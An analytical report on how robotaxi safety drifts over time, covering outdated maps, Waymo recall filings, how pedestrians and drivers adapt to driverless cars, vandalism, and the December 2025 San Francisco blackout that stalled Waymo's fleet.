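Waymo's cars look for changes by comparing live sensor data with the stored map as they drive. Operators can also send out survey vehicles. The GM Cruise patent *Map surveillance system* describes scheduling these surveys by how quickly each kind of map feature has changed, so a district where the city often repaints lanes would get more visits than a quiet suburb.

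The operator then has to confirm the change, since a single report may be wrong. In an example from HERE, two cars have differently mounted sensors, and one detects a stop sign five feet out of place and the other eight feet. Combining many reports separates such errors from signs that have really moved.

When a road goes from three lanes to two, the map edit has to redraw the lane boundaries and reconnect the remaining lanes through the next junction. Waymo says it has automated most of this work and that its mapping team checks some of the changes before the rest of the fleet receives them. That check is important because a bad edit puts the same mistake in every car that receives it.

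Until the new map arrives, the car that found the change can take another route and alert the operations centre and the other cars. The safest response to a serious change is to keep the fleet off the street temporarily. Waymo does not report in its account how long any of these steps takes or how many changes its cars find.

### How many outdated places a car passes

Estimates of how often roads change depend on the unit of road counted. *Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018) cites a figure from TomTom, a map company, that 15 per cent of roads change in some way each year. *Generating Synthetic Deviation Maps for Prior-Enhanced Vectorized HD Map Construction* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on German motorways that found almost 200 major changes in just over five years, which left more than 41 per cent of the maps outdated.

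Lambert and Hays divided six American cities into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted how many had a lasting change to a crossing or lane markings within five months. Nearly 7 squares in 1,000 changed in Pittsburgh, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. A hundred miles of road is about 5,360 such squares end to end, so these rates come to roughly 7 changes per 100 miles per month in Pittsburgh and 0.8 in Palo Alto.

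The number of outdated places a car passes also depends on how long it takes to update the map after each change. In a city with 5 changes per 100 miles of road per month and a 12-day delay, 100 miles of road contain 5 × 12/30, or 2, places where the map is wrong at any time. A robotaxi that drives 140 miles a day, about the average for Waymo's fleet, passes 2.8 of them daily.

The table applies the same calculation to each city. The last column is for maps updated once a quarter, where a change waits 45 days on average to be mapped. According to 42how's *High-Precision Maps* (2022), most Chinese suppliers could update their maps only quarterly.

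| City | Changes per 100 miles of road per month | Outdated places passed per car per day, 1-day delay | 14-day delay | 45-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 7.3 | 0.34 | 4.8 | 15 |
| Detroit | 6.0 | 0.28 | 3.9 | 13 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.9 | 0.23 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Miami | 4.1 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 9 |
| Austin | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Palo Alto | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Lambert and Hays also estimated that one in every 18,124 squares a car enters has changed. That is about one every 340 miles, or about 0.4 a day for a car driving 140 miles a day, which matches the table's figure for Miami with a two-day delay. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would pass about 12,000 outdated places a week.

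Most of these would be harmless. A solid line repainted as a dashed one, for example, rarely causes a crash. A long lane change that crosses ten squares also counts ten times. But the count leaves out signs and signals, as well as temporary changes such as cones and closed lanes, which Lambert and Hays consider far more frequent in cities than permanent ones.

The operator controls one part of this calculation, the delay between a change on the road and the map update. With 100 cars on 1,000 miles of road, an average street gets 14 passes a day, so some car will usually drive past a change within hours. The rest of the delay is the time needed to notice the change, confirm it and edit the map. An operator could use the number of outdated places passed per 1,000 miles as a safety performance indicator, with a much lower threshold for changes that affect who has to stop.

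### Detecting changes automatically

*Trust, but Verify* was the first public dataset for testing whether software can detect outdated maps. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving by Argo's fleet in 2020 and 2021 and selected 1,043 recordings, averaging 54 seconds each. More than 200 contain a real change, which three separate groups of reviewers identified, confirmed and described.

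Real changes were too rare to train on, so the researchers kept them for testing. They trained neural networks on correct maps they had altered, for example by deleting a crossing, adding a cycle lane or changing the colour of a line. The networks judged whether camera images matched a picture of the map.

Lambert and Hays's best network scored 84 per cent on the artificial changes but only 73 per cent on real ones, where guessing would score 50. A version that used a view of the road from above fell from 91 to 67 per cent. They concluded that testing on artificial changes greatly overstates a system's accuracy, and that such networks were still far from accurate enough to use in a car.

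The best network recognised 72 per cent of the changed scenes and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the unchanged ones. Because real changes are rare, it would raise about 6,500 false alarms for each real change it found if it judged every square a car entered. An operator could reduce false alarms by flagging a square only when at least eight out of ten passing cars reported a change. If the cars' errors were independent and one square in 1,000 had really changed, this rule would produce about five false alarms for every four correct ones, but it would miss more than half of the changes. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since faded paint could mislead all ten cars. This is a good reason to keep having people confirm reported changes, although today's commercial systems are presumably better than a network from 2021.

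The dataset also lacks corrected maps, as *Mind the map!* (2023) notes, so it records whether a map matches the street but cannot be used to test whether software makes the right edit. Newer work tries to fill this gap. *ArgoTweak* (2025) breaks large changes down into changes to individual map elements, to make a program's edits easier to explain. *SceneEdited* (2025) sets the task of updating an outdated three-dimensional map from current photographs, and scores the result by its distance from the true geometry. *RTMap* (2025) combines positioning, change detection and map updates from many cars' trips in a single system.

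*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls the reliable detection of every local change an open problem. *WHU-Road3D* (November 2026), a dataset of Chinese streets and expressways, is due to receive new images and map revisions every four years. That is useful for research, but an operator has to find changes within days.

### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo on its way to collect a passenger hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The Robot Report put its speed at 8 miles per hour. The alley's poles stood level with the road instead of behind a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The crash damaged the car but hurt nobody.

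Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with NHTSA, describes a defect that required four conditions at once. A pole had to stand within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception software had to give the pole a low "damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, as when the car pulled over. Finally, there had to be no other object nearby that the car would avoid anyway.

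Nothing in the filing suggests that the alley had changed. The map lacked a hard edge that Waymo's own specifications required, so this was a gap in the map, not drift. Either the map or the software could have kept the car away from the pole if the other failed, but both failed at the same spot.

Waymo fixed both the software and the map. It started producing map updates on the day of the crash and added hard edges near poles. It installed new software in all affected cars between 29 May and 3 June, and every car had the new map by 6 June, 16 days after the crash. The Safety Board decided on 5 June that the old combination of software and map warranted a report. Waymo filed the report, which covered 672 vehicles, on 10 June.

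The filing lists the map as a recalled component alongside the software. This is a useful precedent, because a wrong map can be as dangerous as a software bug and the public should be able to find a record of it. Repairing both was also better than repairing either alone. New map edges protect cars only near poles the mapping team has found, while better software also works in a badly mapped alley.

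### Gates and chains

A map can record that a car park has a gate, but not whether the gate is shut at a given moment. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, without injuring anyone.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 May 2024 and ten days later asked Waymo about seven of these collisions. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo told the agency that it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates. Waymo later reported nine more collisions. It attributed the collisions to how its software had detected or responded to the barriers.

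Waymo fixed the problem with a software release dated 7 November 2024, which reached the whole fleet on 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not give the car's software version. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 1 May 2025, four months after every car had the update, and the company filed it on 12 May for 1,212 vehicles.

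The installation took seven weeks, compared with five days for the pole software. Waymo may have had good reason to go slowly, since software that brakes for anything resembling a chain could stop cars in traffic unnecessarily. But just over two years passed between the first listed collision and the last car's update. For most of that time, the cars regularly encountered closed gates and sometimes failed to handle them.

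Map updates could not have solved this. If a guard puts up a chain every evening and removes it every morning, the street changes twice a day, so even a one-day delay in updating the map is too long. Lambert and Hays likewise leave cones, movable barriers and temporary closures to the car's own object recognition. The map can still mark where gates exist, so that the car approaches them slowly. Temporary changes also caused trouble on faster roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerned cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones.

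### Driving without a detailed map

Cars that drive without a detailed map, as Tesla's do, avoid the cost of maintaining one and the risk of it being outdated. According to *Updating Street Maps using Changes Detected in Satellite Imagery* (2021), vendors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year keeping even ordinary digital maps current. *Exploring HD mapping that scales*, a post by the self-driving company Nuro, warns that a business built on detailed maps might never recover their cost in areas with little traffic.

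The main alternative is online mapping, in which the car works out lane lines and kerbs from its sensors as it drives. These maps are always up to date, but *ArgoTweak* notes that they often lack the accuracy and detail of maps made in advance. *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior Informed HD Map* (Bateman, 2024) found that most published methods get worse with distance from the car, which is where a stored map is most useful.

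Bateman describes a compromise in which the software starts from an old map and corrects it. Roads usually change slowly, so most of the time it would have little to correct. Xu and colleagues tested how well one such method, HRMapNet, works when the old map is wrong. With a correct map, it scored 83.6 out of 100 for locating lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings. Shifting the whole map by half a metre lowered the score to 61.0. Adding nonexistent lanes to a fifth of the lane groups lowered it to 66.6, and removing lanes from a fifth of the groups lowered it to 74.4.

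These results support the critics' worry that a wrong map can make a car's view of the road worse. But Xu and colleagues did not report a run with no map, so the results do not show whether a wrong map is worse than none. They also did not retrain the network on the wrong maps, so it could not learn from these errors. They measured the accuracy of lines on a map, which is only loosely related to crashes.

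The evidence so far favours keeping detailed maps, and operators can test how their cars drive when a map is wrong. They could delete stop signs, move kerbs and reverse lanes in a copy of the map, then run the software with it in simulation and on a closed track to see which errors it handles. The results would show which streets with outdated maps are still inside the ODD, and how quickly the operator has to close the others to its cars.

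## How other road users change their behaviour around driverless cars

People can change how they behave around driverless cars while a street's paint and signs stay the same. When a robotaxi service opens, few pedestrians or drivers have met its cars, so the operator's early evidence describes how people treat an unfamiliar car. A Los Angeles Times columnist recalls in *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) that delighted pedestrians used to photograph every Waymo that passed. If people who see the cars daily learn that they always seem to wait, some will step out later or merge closer, and the operator's older evidence will describe habits that people have dropped. This is drift, even if the ODD, the map and the software have not changed.

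### The crossing game

In the best-known account of this learning, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) models a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as players in a game of chicken, each better off if the other gives way. He explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere.

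A pedestrian in this game steps out when *G* > *p* × *H*, where *G* is the gain from crossing now, *p* is the chance that the car fails to yield and *H* is the harm if it hits them. Suppose, for illustration, that saving a 20-second wait is a gain of 1 unit and being hit is a harm of 100,000 units. If one human driver in 1,000 would fail to yield, the expected harm is 100 units, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car fails to yield once in a million times, the expected harm is 0.1 units, so the pedestrian crosses.

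When driverless cars brake better, people step in front of them more often, which cancels part of the safety gain. Suppose that people step out once every 1,000 miles in the first month, and that the cars fail to stop one time in a million. The fleet would then hit someone once in a billion miles. If people learn to step out twenty times as often, it would hit someone every 50 million miles with the same software.

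People may also step out when a car is closer, which is more dangerous because software can reduce a car's stopping distance only so far. At 25 miles per hour, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14.5 metres to stop. It stops in time for someone who steps out 20 metres ahead, but hits someone who steps out 12 metres ahead at about 13 miles per hour. Repeatedly crossing safely at 20 metres does not teach a pedestrian whether 12 metres is safe.

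The game assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. Waymo's roof sensors make its cars easy to recognise. The game also assumes that the cars always yield, which is less certain. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos in a week that did not stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, he could make a car stop by darting into the street.

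This is one man's account of one crossing, but if cars drive past people who wait politely and stop for people who dart out, people will learn to dart out.

### Pedestrians in simulators and surveys

Most research on whether people cross more readily in front of driverless cars uses simulators and questionnaires, and the results conflict. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on automated lorries, summarises several of these studies. In one, Dommes and colleagues (2021) had 30 younger and 30 older people cross a virtual street in Versailles. Participants set off later and took longer to cross in front of automated cars. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane, they accepted shorter gaps in front of an ordinary car that was approaching in the far lane and might not stop.

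By contrast, the 493 Australians who answered an online questionnaire were more willing to take a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one, and thought it less dangerous (*Wait or cross?*, 2026). *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger* cites further experiments in which people were less likely to cross once they recognised a car as automated.

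The findings may conflict only because researchers studied people at different stages of familiarity with automated cars. Participants in virtual reality studies are usually encountering one for the first time, so it is sensible for them to hesitate. These studies cannot show how the same people would behave after living beside a Waymo depot for two years.

### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded on real roads and that were published for researchers. They compared every case in which a human driver changed lanes into the space in front of the Waymo with cases in which drivers cut in front of other human-driven cars within 75 metres.

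| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Share with a gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Share with a gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The typical gap was two metres shorter in front of the Waymo, and it was still shorter (7.51 against 9.25 metres) when the researchers compared only cars moving at similar speeds. But gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo.

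Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter cut-ins in front of Waymo cars. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, or they may judge, correctly, that a car which brakes reliably needs less room. They also acknowledge that the larger gap Waymo cars leave ahead could produce shorter cut-ins without any change in other drivers' behaviour.

These cut-ins are less dangerous than the headline suggests, because the median car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo and so was pulling away. Alhuraish and colleagues treat this as a higher closing speed, but by their own time-to-collision measure the gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases. Their figures also need an independent check, because the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, cannot be larger than the median gap at entry if both describe the same cut-ins.

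The study compares two groups at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether drivers learn. A 2021 paper introduced the dataset, so Waymo recorded at least most of these scenes when few drivers had encountered a car with nobody at the wheel. The scenes are therefore a useful baseline for repeating the measurement today.

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch field test in which 18 people drove their own cars in a controlled setting and met an ordinary car and one made to look self-driving. The drivers accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the apparently automated car and merged closer to it after overtaking. Because a person was driving that car too, the difference comes at least partly from the drivers' expectations. Drivers may therefore adapt to the reputation of driverless cars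 before they have any experience with one.

### Following closely

*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that in early tests in Texas, people followed an automated Chevrolet more closely than they followed a human driver. The review also cites later work which found that the reaction depended on how much drivers trusted the technology, and that aggressive drivers were more inclined to exploit it.

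However, close following does not necessarily mean that drivers have changed. *Beyond behavioural change* tested three explanations for the shorter headways behind automated cars in data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, and found that all of them contributed. The automated cars' steady driving mattered in particular, because drivers can follow a car more closely without braking if it holds its speed. In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang used Waymo data and found that drivers behind the automated car drove more smoothly, but no more or less safely.

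### More assertive cars

Caution also has drawbacks for the operator. Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians would slow driverless cars down in cities. Riders interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained of cars that let everyone else go first and braked hard whenever another driver cut in.

Waymo has responded by changing how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that it had been making them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary for growing in San Francisco because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry will now cross a double yellow line to get round it.

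Waymo has confirmed the policy change, but the evidence of its effects is anecdotal. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. A passenger who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown now happily takes them there.

When a software update makes driverless cars more assertive, other road users have to relearn how the cars behave. A driver who has found that Waymos always give way at four-way stops may keep going out of turn after the cars have started taking their turn. The weeks after such an update could therefore be riskier than those before it or long after it. California's 2026 rules do not require a permit amendment for this kind of update, so operators have to watch for the problem themselves.

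The benefit of influencing nearby drivers may also fade. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes simulated cars programmed to do this. Over repeated encounters, online participants learned to ignore the cars' moves, and ten people in a driving simulator learned to anticipate and avoid them. The samples were small, and it is easier to ignore a car's moves when nobody can get hurt.

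*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposed a stronger remedy, in which an automated car penalises people after they take its right of way. This reduced repeat offences in an online experiment, but it would be a poor policy on real streets, where the punished driver may have children in the back and may never meet the fleet again. A better rule is for driverless cars to be assertive about taking their turn but always stop for a person in the road.

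### Blocking and vandalism

Some people interfere with driverless cars on purpose. On 10 February 2024, a Waymo taxi had just dropped off a customer in San Francisco's Chinatown when a crowd surrounded it, smashed its windows and threw a firework inside, as Aktuálně.cz's *Rozvášněný dav se vrhl na elektrický autonomní taxík. Auto zcela shořelo* (2024) reported. The car burned out, but nobody was hurt.

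The largest attack came during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) reported that five Waymos burned on 8 June 2025, and a company representative told Fortune (2025) that at least six were damaged. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025) reported that Waymo removed its cars from downtown with guidance from the police and did not think the protests were about the company. Waymo also temporarily disabled the cars' ability to drive there, according to 404 Media's *Waymo pauses service in downtown LA neighborhood* (2025), and suspended service in part of San Francisco, according to SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025).

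Waymo restricted the domain for a reason unrelated to roads, weather or software. It handled this well because it could redraw the boundary within about a day, without first having to decide how its cars should behave in a riot.

Smaller attacks are harder to deal with by moving the boundary of the operational design domain. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that Denver police link one man to about 30 incidents since Waymo launched there in September 2026. He blocks the cars with his Toyota, sets traffic cones around them and throws eggs. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* adds that Waymo has spent about $2,000 on cleaning and took each car out of service to clean it. Prosecutors at first saw no crime because there was no damage, though they were still gathering evidence.

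The man's method works only because the cars do not drive past cones. A car that did would be worse at real roadworks, so the police and the courts have to deal with the problem.

A driverless car's caution can trap its passengers when someone attacks it. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco spent six minutes punching the windows of a Waymo with three people inside, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which relayed a New York Times report. Support staff told the passengers to stay put, and the car left only when the attacker had moved far enough away. A human driver might have edged forward. Waymo needs a procedure for these attacks, such as calling the police early.

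### Institutions that adapted

Public bodies have begun advising people on how to act around driverless cars. After Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta, the school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see one near a stop (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). In March 2026, the City of San Antonio published advice for residents, *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio*, which addresses how to deal with a car that has no driver to make eye contact with.

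On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco to clear debris when a Waymo began trying to pass them. The officers improvised by closing the gap with their patrol cars, as Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. They had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards.

These adjustments can make an operator's record overstate how safe its software is. If a bus driver keeps children on the kerb until a Waymo has gone by, there is no crash and perhaps no report, just as a safety monitor's intervention doesn't appear in the crash figures. Operators should ask schools and police for such cases and log them as if the cars had needed help.

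### How large the effect is

So far, the crash data support the view that other road users' adaptation to driverless cars has only small effects. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as its mileage has grown. But better software could have offset worse behaviour by other people, since the crash figures reflect both.

Crashes that other road users cause are a better place to look for changes in their behaviour. Of the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, 48 involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo from behind, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. In 24 of these, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so inattention is the more likely cause. Adaptation could matter more in the 13 where the Waymo was moving and the six where it was yielding, because the other drivers may have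 misjudged what it would do. Without the same counts for earlier years, it is impossible to tell whether such crashes are increasing.

Others argue that people will get used to the cars and traffic will become calmer. The smoother following that Lu and colleagues found is some support, but it concerns only the car directly behind. The journalist John Lorinc describes the evidence of calmer streets as anecdotal. City injury totals do not support either side. San Francisco counted 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), which calls this a rise of 2.6 per cent, though it is 0.4 per cent. Waymo has only about a tenth of the city's ride-hailing market, according to a figure Lorinc cites, so its influence on other road users could not be separated from the other causes of injuries in these totals.

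### What an operator would have to measure

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that no large dataset tracks how people interact with automated vehicles over time and as the vehicles become more common. Operators could build one from recordings they already make. For each city and month since launch, they would need to measure how far away the vehicle is when pedestrians step out, how large a gap drivers cut into, and how much space following cars leave. *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions* found that this last measure is the best indicator of changed following behaviour. Operators should count deliberate blockings separately, because a single person, such as one man in Denver, can double the total.

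Two controls would let an operator interpret the numbers. First, because its cars also record how human drivers treat one another, it can check whether gaps are shrinking only in front of its own vehicles or everywhere in the city. Second, it should label each encounter with the software version and, after an update that makes the cars more assertive, keep the old version running in part of the fleet for a while.

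Operators can detect a change in this kind of safety performance indicator far sooner than a change in crashes. An operator would need about 830 cut-ins to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 9.1 to 12 per cent in the share that are under five metres. The scenes that Alhuraish and colleagues searched contained 706 cut-ins in about 65 hours of driving. Even if ordinary traffic produced a tenth as many per hour, a hundred cars could record enough in a day. An average can hide a reckless minority, so the threshold should apply to the shortest gaps and to the people who step into the road latest, because a car that brakes perfectly can still hit someone in those cases.

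## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Other road users change their habits over months, but on Saturday 20 December 2025, conditions changed across nearly a third of San Francisco in one afternoon. A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in front of the dark signals with their hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

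The fullest accounts are two filings to the CPUC. Waymo (2026) filed in January, and the city replied in February with SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the filings with PG&E's start time for the blackout, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, and messages between the mayor and Waymo from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

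| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic signals fail |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's main outage begins, and it peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have power cuts |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
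| About 5 pm | The cars' requests to remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells Lurie that all the locations he reported are clear |
| Sunday | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases.

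### Why the cars waited

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should go, and it stays where it is until they reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explained that the car normally proceeds once it has their advice.

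On 20 December the requests came in what Waymo called "a concentrated spike", and the staff fell behind. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step out of caution during its early deployment and said the step had worked in smaller outages.

The cars coped well for the first few hours. Waymo has not explained why requests surged at about 5 pm, two hours after the outage peaked. The sun had set a few minutes earlier and traffic was heavy, so junctions may have become harder for the software to interpret than they were by day. This explanation is conjecture, but it would fit Koopman and Fratrik's warning about combinations of conditions.

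Accounts differ on the phone network's role. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo blamed the backlog and did not mention a lost connection. Since nearly all the stopped cars later drove on, most could probably still reach the staff at least some of the time. Poor coverage may have lengthened some waits, but the backlog better explains most of them.

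### One dark signal and thousands

Waymo's cars had a procedure for dark signals, but the company had not planned for so many cars meeting them at once. Engineers write an ODD for a single vehicle, so it can list dark signals as inside or outside the domain but usually has no place to record how many cars may face one at the same time. Waymo's cars shared one pool of staff, so a car could handle a dark signal only while few other cars needed help.

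A simple queue with invented numbers shows how quickly a signal failure can overload the staff who answer the cars' requests. Suppose that 800 cars each send a request once every 80 minutes of driving. The staff receive 10 requests a minute and can answer 20, so cars hardly wait. If the signals then fail and each car sends a request every 20 minutes, the staff receive 40 a minute, twice as many as they can answer.

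After ten minutes the cars have sent 400 requests and the staff have answered 200, so 200 cars are standing still. At 20 answers a minute, a car that sends a request then will wait ten minutes. Even if the power came back immediately and requests fell to 10 a minute, the staff would still need about 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

This calculation slightly overstates the delay, because a stationary car sends no new requests. Allowing for that, about 160 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, for about eight minutes each. The queue would stop growing once 400 cars, half the fleet, were stuck in the street. The other 400 would then send as many requests as the staff could answer, and each stuck car would wait 20 minutes.

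One car can sensibly wait a minute at a dark junction, and other drivers can go round it. But when two hundred cars wait, several may be at the same junction. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may then clear a car stuck behind another that is still waiting. Smith suggests that breaking the jam could mean clearing particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

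Suspending the service did not clear the streets either, because cars that were already out still had to park or cross dark junctions to reach a depot. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. This was a good plan, but it would have worked better at 3 pm, when the signals were already out and Waymo's remote staff were not yet overloaded.

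Shared failures have also stalled other driverless fleets. Cruise's cars stopped in San Francisco in 2023 when the phone network was overloaded, and Baidu's stopped in Wuhan three months after the blackout.

### Ambulances and fire engines

The city's records contain three cases in which a Waymo held up the fire department. One was the car at the substation, another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue in Chinatown. At 5:32 and 5:37 pm, dispatchers had sent robotaxi companies messages to avoid that area. At 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about a car blocking the avenue.

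Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That evening, 911 emergency calls were about 40 per cent above average. The hotline therefore had the same weakness as remote assistance, because the blackout both increased the need for it and kept its staff busy.

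The hotline had failed before. According to SFMTA, on 8 June 2025 dispatchers made five calls to it, totalling 38 minutes, without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. Although a blackout across a third of the city may be hard to plan for, Waymo had six months to fix a hotline that would probably fail again in a bigger emergency.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight. It found six in the same kind of search for the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks its staff recorded too few incidents because they were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the cars' effect from that of the blackout.

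### Waymo's defence

Waymo argues that the outage was the main cause of the gridlock, since police had to direct traffic by hand and the city told people to stay at home. It told the CPUC that its cars recognised inactive signals in the vast majority of cases. It also said that ordinary congestion or other people's driving had caused some of the 1,593 stops, and that it knew of only two cars that emergency crews had moved. The city counted at least four such incidents.

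The defence is fair for individual cars. They made fewer than one long stop for every four dark signals they crossed, and some of those stops had nothing to do with signals. But a success rate per junction is the wrong measure here, because a fleet can cross most junctions correctly and still block an ambulance at one of the others. A count of cars stopped at the same time, which was also missing in Wuhan, would have revealed the problem before the mayor raised the alarm.

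Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without phone service. He blamed regulators for requiring a connection and argued that less human interference would make the cars safer. He may be right that the cars needed less help than they requested. But Waymo says it chose the confirmation step itself, so the regulators' rule doesn't explain why the cars waited for an answer.

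### What Waymo changed

In its post, Waymo promised better emergency plans, updated training for emergency crews, and software that would give its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It told the CPUC that it had two new tools in place by the end of January. One alerts staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and the other lets Waymo mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In March it said it was also training its hotline staff further and sorting problems by urgency.

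Cutting the number of requests is a better remedy than hiring more staff. In the queue example, doubling the staff would only just match the demand, but if the cars sent a quarter as many requests, they would hardly wait. CBS News reported that about 70 people were on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, or about 36 for each person on duty. At China's minimum ratio of one remote operator for every three cars, Waymo would have needed more than 800 operators.

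A more decisive car may sometimes go when it should have waited. Waymo could estimate this risk from how often staff answered that day's requests by telling a car to stay put, and publishing that figure would show whether the confirmations were needed. If staff almost never did so, the confirmations were adding little safety and Waymo was right to reduce them. If they did so once in fifty requests, the new software needs to catch those cases itself.

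The surge alert is weaker because it goes off only once the queue is forming. The first traffic signals failed five hours before the requests surged. Waymo should start reducing its fleet when the power fails, and it can learn of the outage from the utility or its own cars.

### The city and the regulators

At first the CPUC said only that it was looking into the stalled cars. At a conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to tell the commission publicly how many stalls there had been, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily released the total but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. The city still cannot get data on where the cars stopped or for how long.

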